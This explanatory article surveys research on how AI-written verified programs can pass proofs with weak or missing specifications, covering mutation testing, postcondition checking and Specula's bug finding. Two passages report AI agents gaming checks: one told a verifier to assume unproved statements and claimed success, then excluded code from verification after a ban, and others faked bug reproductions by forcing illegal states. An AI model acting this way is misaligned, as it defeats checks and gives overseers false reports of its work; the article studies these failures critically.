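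How often verifiers accept AI-written programs depends heavily on what the programs have to satisfy. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve three sets of programming exercises, with ten attempts at each. Following a method from 2025, the model wrote its solutions in Dafny, and Dafny's compiler turned them into Python. The team checked whether each solution that Dafny accepted had a postcondition, and whether any postcondition used a term defined in a separate specification file.

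| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted by Dafny (%) | 99.1 | 97.2 | 92.2 |
| Of these, with any postcondition (%) | 5.3 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Of these, tied to the separate specification (%) | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing tie does not prove that a specification is empty. A programmer can write a good postcondition directly into the program without referring to another file, and a postcondition tied to the specification can still be trivial. The middle row avoids this problem. On HumanEval, almost 95% of the accepted solutions had no postcondition at all, so Dafny had proved, for example, that the program finishes and stays within its array bounds, but nothing general about the answer.

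The 2025 method was never meant to guarantee more than that. The example in its prompt has no postcondition and is followed by sample inputs and outputs, which Dafny assumes to be right and the program checks when it runs. Most of the solutions were correct too, since 92.6% of all attempts at HumanEval passed the basic tests. Vempaty and colleagues object to how people summarise such results, because a reader who sees "99.1% verified" will probably think that Dafny proved the answers correct.

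Vempaty and colleagues' own system, VCG, rejects any component whose postcondition has no connection to the specification. They used it to write Rust programs for two sets of exercises. Of the programs in which every component had passed, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on the other. Inadequate specifications are the most obvious possible cause, but the failures could also come from the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that connects the programs to the tests, or errors in the tests. The researchers did not determine how many failures each caused.

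### An encoder that worked for the smallest keys

A program can pass its proofs and still compute the wrong thing. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an experiment that shows this, in which AI agents wrote a collection of security programs in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. The verifier proved 49,280 statements about these programs. One of them implements FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and part of it packs a message into a list of numbers, a few bits in each.

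The agent's program always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The verifier accepted the program, and it passed the official test vectors (published inputs with their correct outputs) for the smallest size. It failed the vectors for the larger sizes, which revealed the mistake.

Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, resulting from a misreading of the standard. It would be more accurate to say that the specification was missing. According to Philipp's own table, the proofs about FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array. Nobody had specified how many bits belong in each number, so the proofs didn't check it. For a few simpler programs, including the hash functions and part of the encryption code, the agents did prove that the output matched a mathematical model.

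Another agent-written program implemented SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. To derive a key, SSH hashes four values in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped the second and third. Every proof succeeded. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, the most common implementation, also succeeded because it does not use the derived keys, but the first encrypted message failed. If the agent had tested its program only against another copy of itself, both copies would have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have passed.

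### One bad specification to practise on

Vempaty and colleagues illustrate a weak specification with the task of finding the largest number in a list. Slightly simplified, their example is:

```
SPECIFICATION                           IMPLEMENTATION

requires: a has at least one element    m = 0
ensures:  m >= 0                        return m
```

For the list [5, 3, 7], the program returns 0 instead of the largest element, 7. It still provably meets the specification, which is too weak because it only requires the result to be at least 0. The specification is also too strict, since it rejects −2, the correct answer for [−5, −2].

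Checking that a postcondition refers to a separate specification takes less than a hundredth of a second. If the specification file defines `is_max(a, m)` correctly but the postcondition is only `m >= 0`, the check rejects the program because the postcondition doesn't use `is_max`. The check accepts a postcondition that uses `is_max` even if somebody has defined `is_max(a, m)` as `m >= 0`. It also rejects a correct postcondition if the author writes out the definition instead of using the name `is_max`.

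### Searching for wrong programs

A more direct test is to look for a wrong program that the verifier accepts. In the example, "return 1000" is such a program, and it shows that the specification is too weak. Ma and colleagues had language models search for such programs when they vetted the specifications in SWE-Proof.

On a large system, finding a wrong program that passes verification can take many attempts. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of code in IronFleet functions they chose, then runs the verifier on the result. To find a version that no longer discarded repeated requests but still passed, the tool needed 18 attempts on average for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for a third. This was hard partly because IronFleet's protocol is described separately from its code, so a change to one passes only with a matching change to the other. A search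 that finds nothing is weak evidence that the specification is right, because a wrong program may satisfy the specification but fail verification for lack of a suitable proof.

Mutation testing does this search systematically, making one small change to the program at a time. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automates it for Dafny with 40 types of change, such as replacing one comparison with another or deleting a statement. Some of these are based on corrections that programmers had made to real Dafny projects. In the example, changing `m = 0` to `m = 1` produces a program that still passes, which suggests that the specification is weak.

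As with SWE-Proof's altered programs, a change that passes may also be harmless, and somebody has to tell the two cases apart. MutDafny produced 118,458 altered versions of 794 programs, of which 30,459 passed the verifier. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 of these by hand, from 24 programs, which took one person eight hours:

| Verdict | Altered versions |
|---|---:|
| Pointed to a weak specification | 77 |
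| Behaved exactly like the original | 157 |
| Unclear | 50 |

The 77 came from five weak specifications. One, for inserting a number into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the new number, so a program that did nothing would pass. Three of the others accepted an empty list where the program should have returned certain elements of its input, the same gap as in GPT-4's specification for shared elements.

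MutDafny took an average of 22 minutes per program, though half the programs needed between 2 and 13. It can miss a weak specification because a single small change to the program may not be enough to expose the weakness, as with IronFleet. It can also miss one because Dafny checks loop invariants along with the postcondition. For example, a correct loop that finds the maximum of a list of non-negative numbers might have the invariant that no element covered so far exceeds `m`, but only `m >= 0` as its postcondition. Changing `y > m` to `y < m` makes the loop compute the minimum. The verifier rejects this change because it breaks the invariant, so MutDafny counts the error as detected even though the postcondition would have allowed it.

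### Running the postcondition

Post2Exe, a tool by Xie and colleagues, translates a Verus postcondition into ordinary code and runs it on outputs already known to be right or wrong, so it needs neither a proof nor a program under test. For example, the postcondition `m >= 0` is too weak because it accepts the wrong answer 5 for [5, 3, 7], and too strict because it rejects the right answer for [−5, −2].

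The main work is collecting correct and incorrect outputs. Correct ones come from a trusted program. To get incorrect ones, Xie and colleagues had a language model write flawed versions of each program, used a mutation tool to make more, and altered correct outputs directly. Post2Exe could translate 85% of the postconditions. Experts had to review the rest by hand, including those about infinitely many numbers, which no program can test one by one.

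The method can still miss a kind of wrong output that nobody included in the tests. Agarwal and colleagues, who test specifications in a similar way, found that their measured success rate kept falling as they added more varied tests. They also found that contestants' hacks exposed errors that Codeforces' official tests had missed.

Checking the specification can reveal problems that ordinary tests of a program cannot. Vempaty and colleagues found that of the 1,316 VCG programs that passed both the verifier and the hidden tests on the second set of exercises, only 535 (41%) also passed a group of checks that included Post2Exe and a comparison with the official precondition. Some may have failed because of a harmless difference, such as a missing limit on the length of a list. But the programs had passed the tests, so most of the failures were probably in the specifications. A faulty specification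 does no damage until somebody changes the program and relies on the verifier to catch mistakes.

### Test vectors and human reviewers

Test vectors, by contrast, check the program without using the specification. A single test with input [5, 3, 7] and expected output 7 is enough to expose "return 0". It would not expose the weak specification if the program happened to be correct. For cryptography, test vectors take almost no effort to obtain, because standards bodies publish them. For most other software, somebody has to work out the right answers first. Test vectors cover only the cases people chose, and FrodoKEM's encoder would have passed if the agent had tried only the smallest size. They also have to come from a different source than the program. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the program and its tests can make the same wrong assumption in both.

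Anyone who knows that the program should find a maximum will see the problem with `m >= 0` in seconds. But at least two experts reviewed each of the specifications in which Post2Exe later found gaps, and Amazon's errors survived for years despite code review. Amazon's engineers found many related errors after Priya and colleagues showed them what to look for, so review may work much better when reviewers have a specific fault in mind.

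People also notice when an agent avoids a proof. While writing one of Philipp's programs, an agent that could not complete a proof told the verifier to assume the missing statements, then reported success. Philipp noticed and banned the practice, but the agent later excluded whole sections of code from verification instead. He could not ban this entirely, because some code, such as networking code, has to stay outside the proof. Philipp estimates that supervising and reviewing three of the programs, including FrodoKEM and SSH, took about 16 hours. People are also needed to choose what to prove, since no tool could have decided whether IronFleet should guarantee that it carries out each request only once.

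### Specifications as a way to find bugs

A faulty specification does much less damage when people use it to look for bugs than when they use it to certify that there are none. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which AI agents write specifications for existing software without human help. When run on 48 open-source systems, including the database MongoDB and a part of the GCC compiler that coordinates parallel threads, it found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. Cheng and colleagues have reported 89 to developers, who have so far confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

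Specula's agents use TLA+, a language for describing systems that move from one state to another, to write a model of what the code does and a set of invariants, such as that a server never reports an entry as saved before writing it to its own log. The agents then record what the real program does as it runs and confirm that the model allows it. A model checker searches the states that the model can reach, under every possible order of events, for one that breaks an invariant. If it finds one, an agent has to write a test that makes the real program fail in the same way.

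The last step protects the user from bad specifications. Agents had to repair the model for all 48 systems and revise the invariants for 36. About half of the violations they tried to reproduce were real bugs, and nearly all the others came from a mistake in the model or an invariant. One invariant, that the two gateways of a network link are never both on standby, took four revisions because the model checker kept finding legitimate situations in which they are. Failed tests exposed these mistakes, whereas with an attempted proof somebody would have had to notice them by reading.

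On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs. Claude Code, which lacks this machinery, found two with the same underlying model and instructions, or three with the standard TLA+ tools. Specula also cost more, at a median of $57 per system, and took a median of just under four hours. One bug it found was a deadlock in GCC, in which threads wait for each other forever. The deadlock had been there for at least five years, because it occurs only if one thread finishes a task at exactly the wrong moment.

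Results depend heavily on the language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of Opus 4.8, Specula found only 10 of the 62 bugs, and in six cases the agent violated its instructions by forcing the program into an illegal state, "reproducing" a bug that did not exist. Even with Opus 4.8, Cheng and colleagues do not guarantee that the invariants cover everything a system should do or that the model of the system fully matches the code, so a system in which Specula finds nothing may still have bugs.
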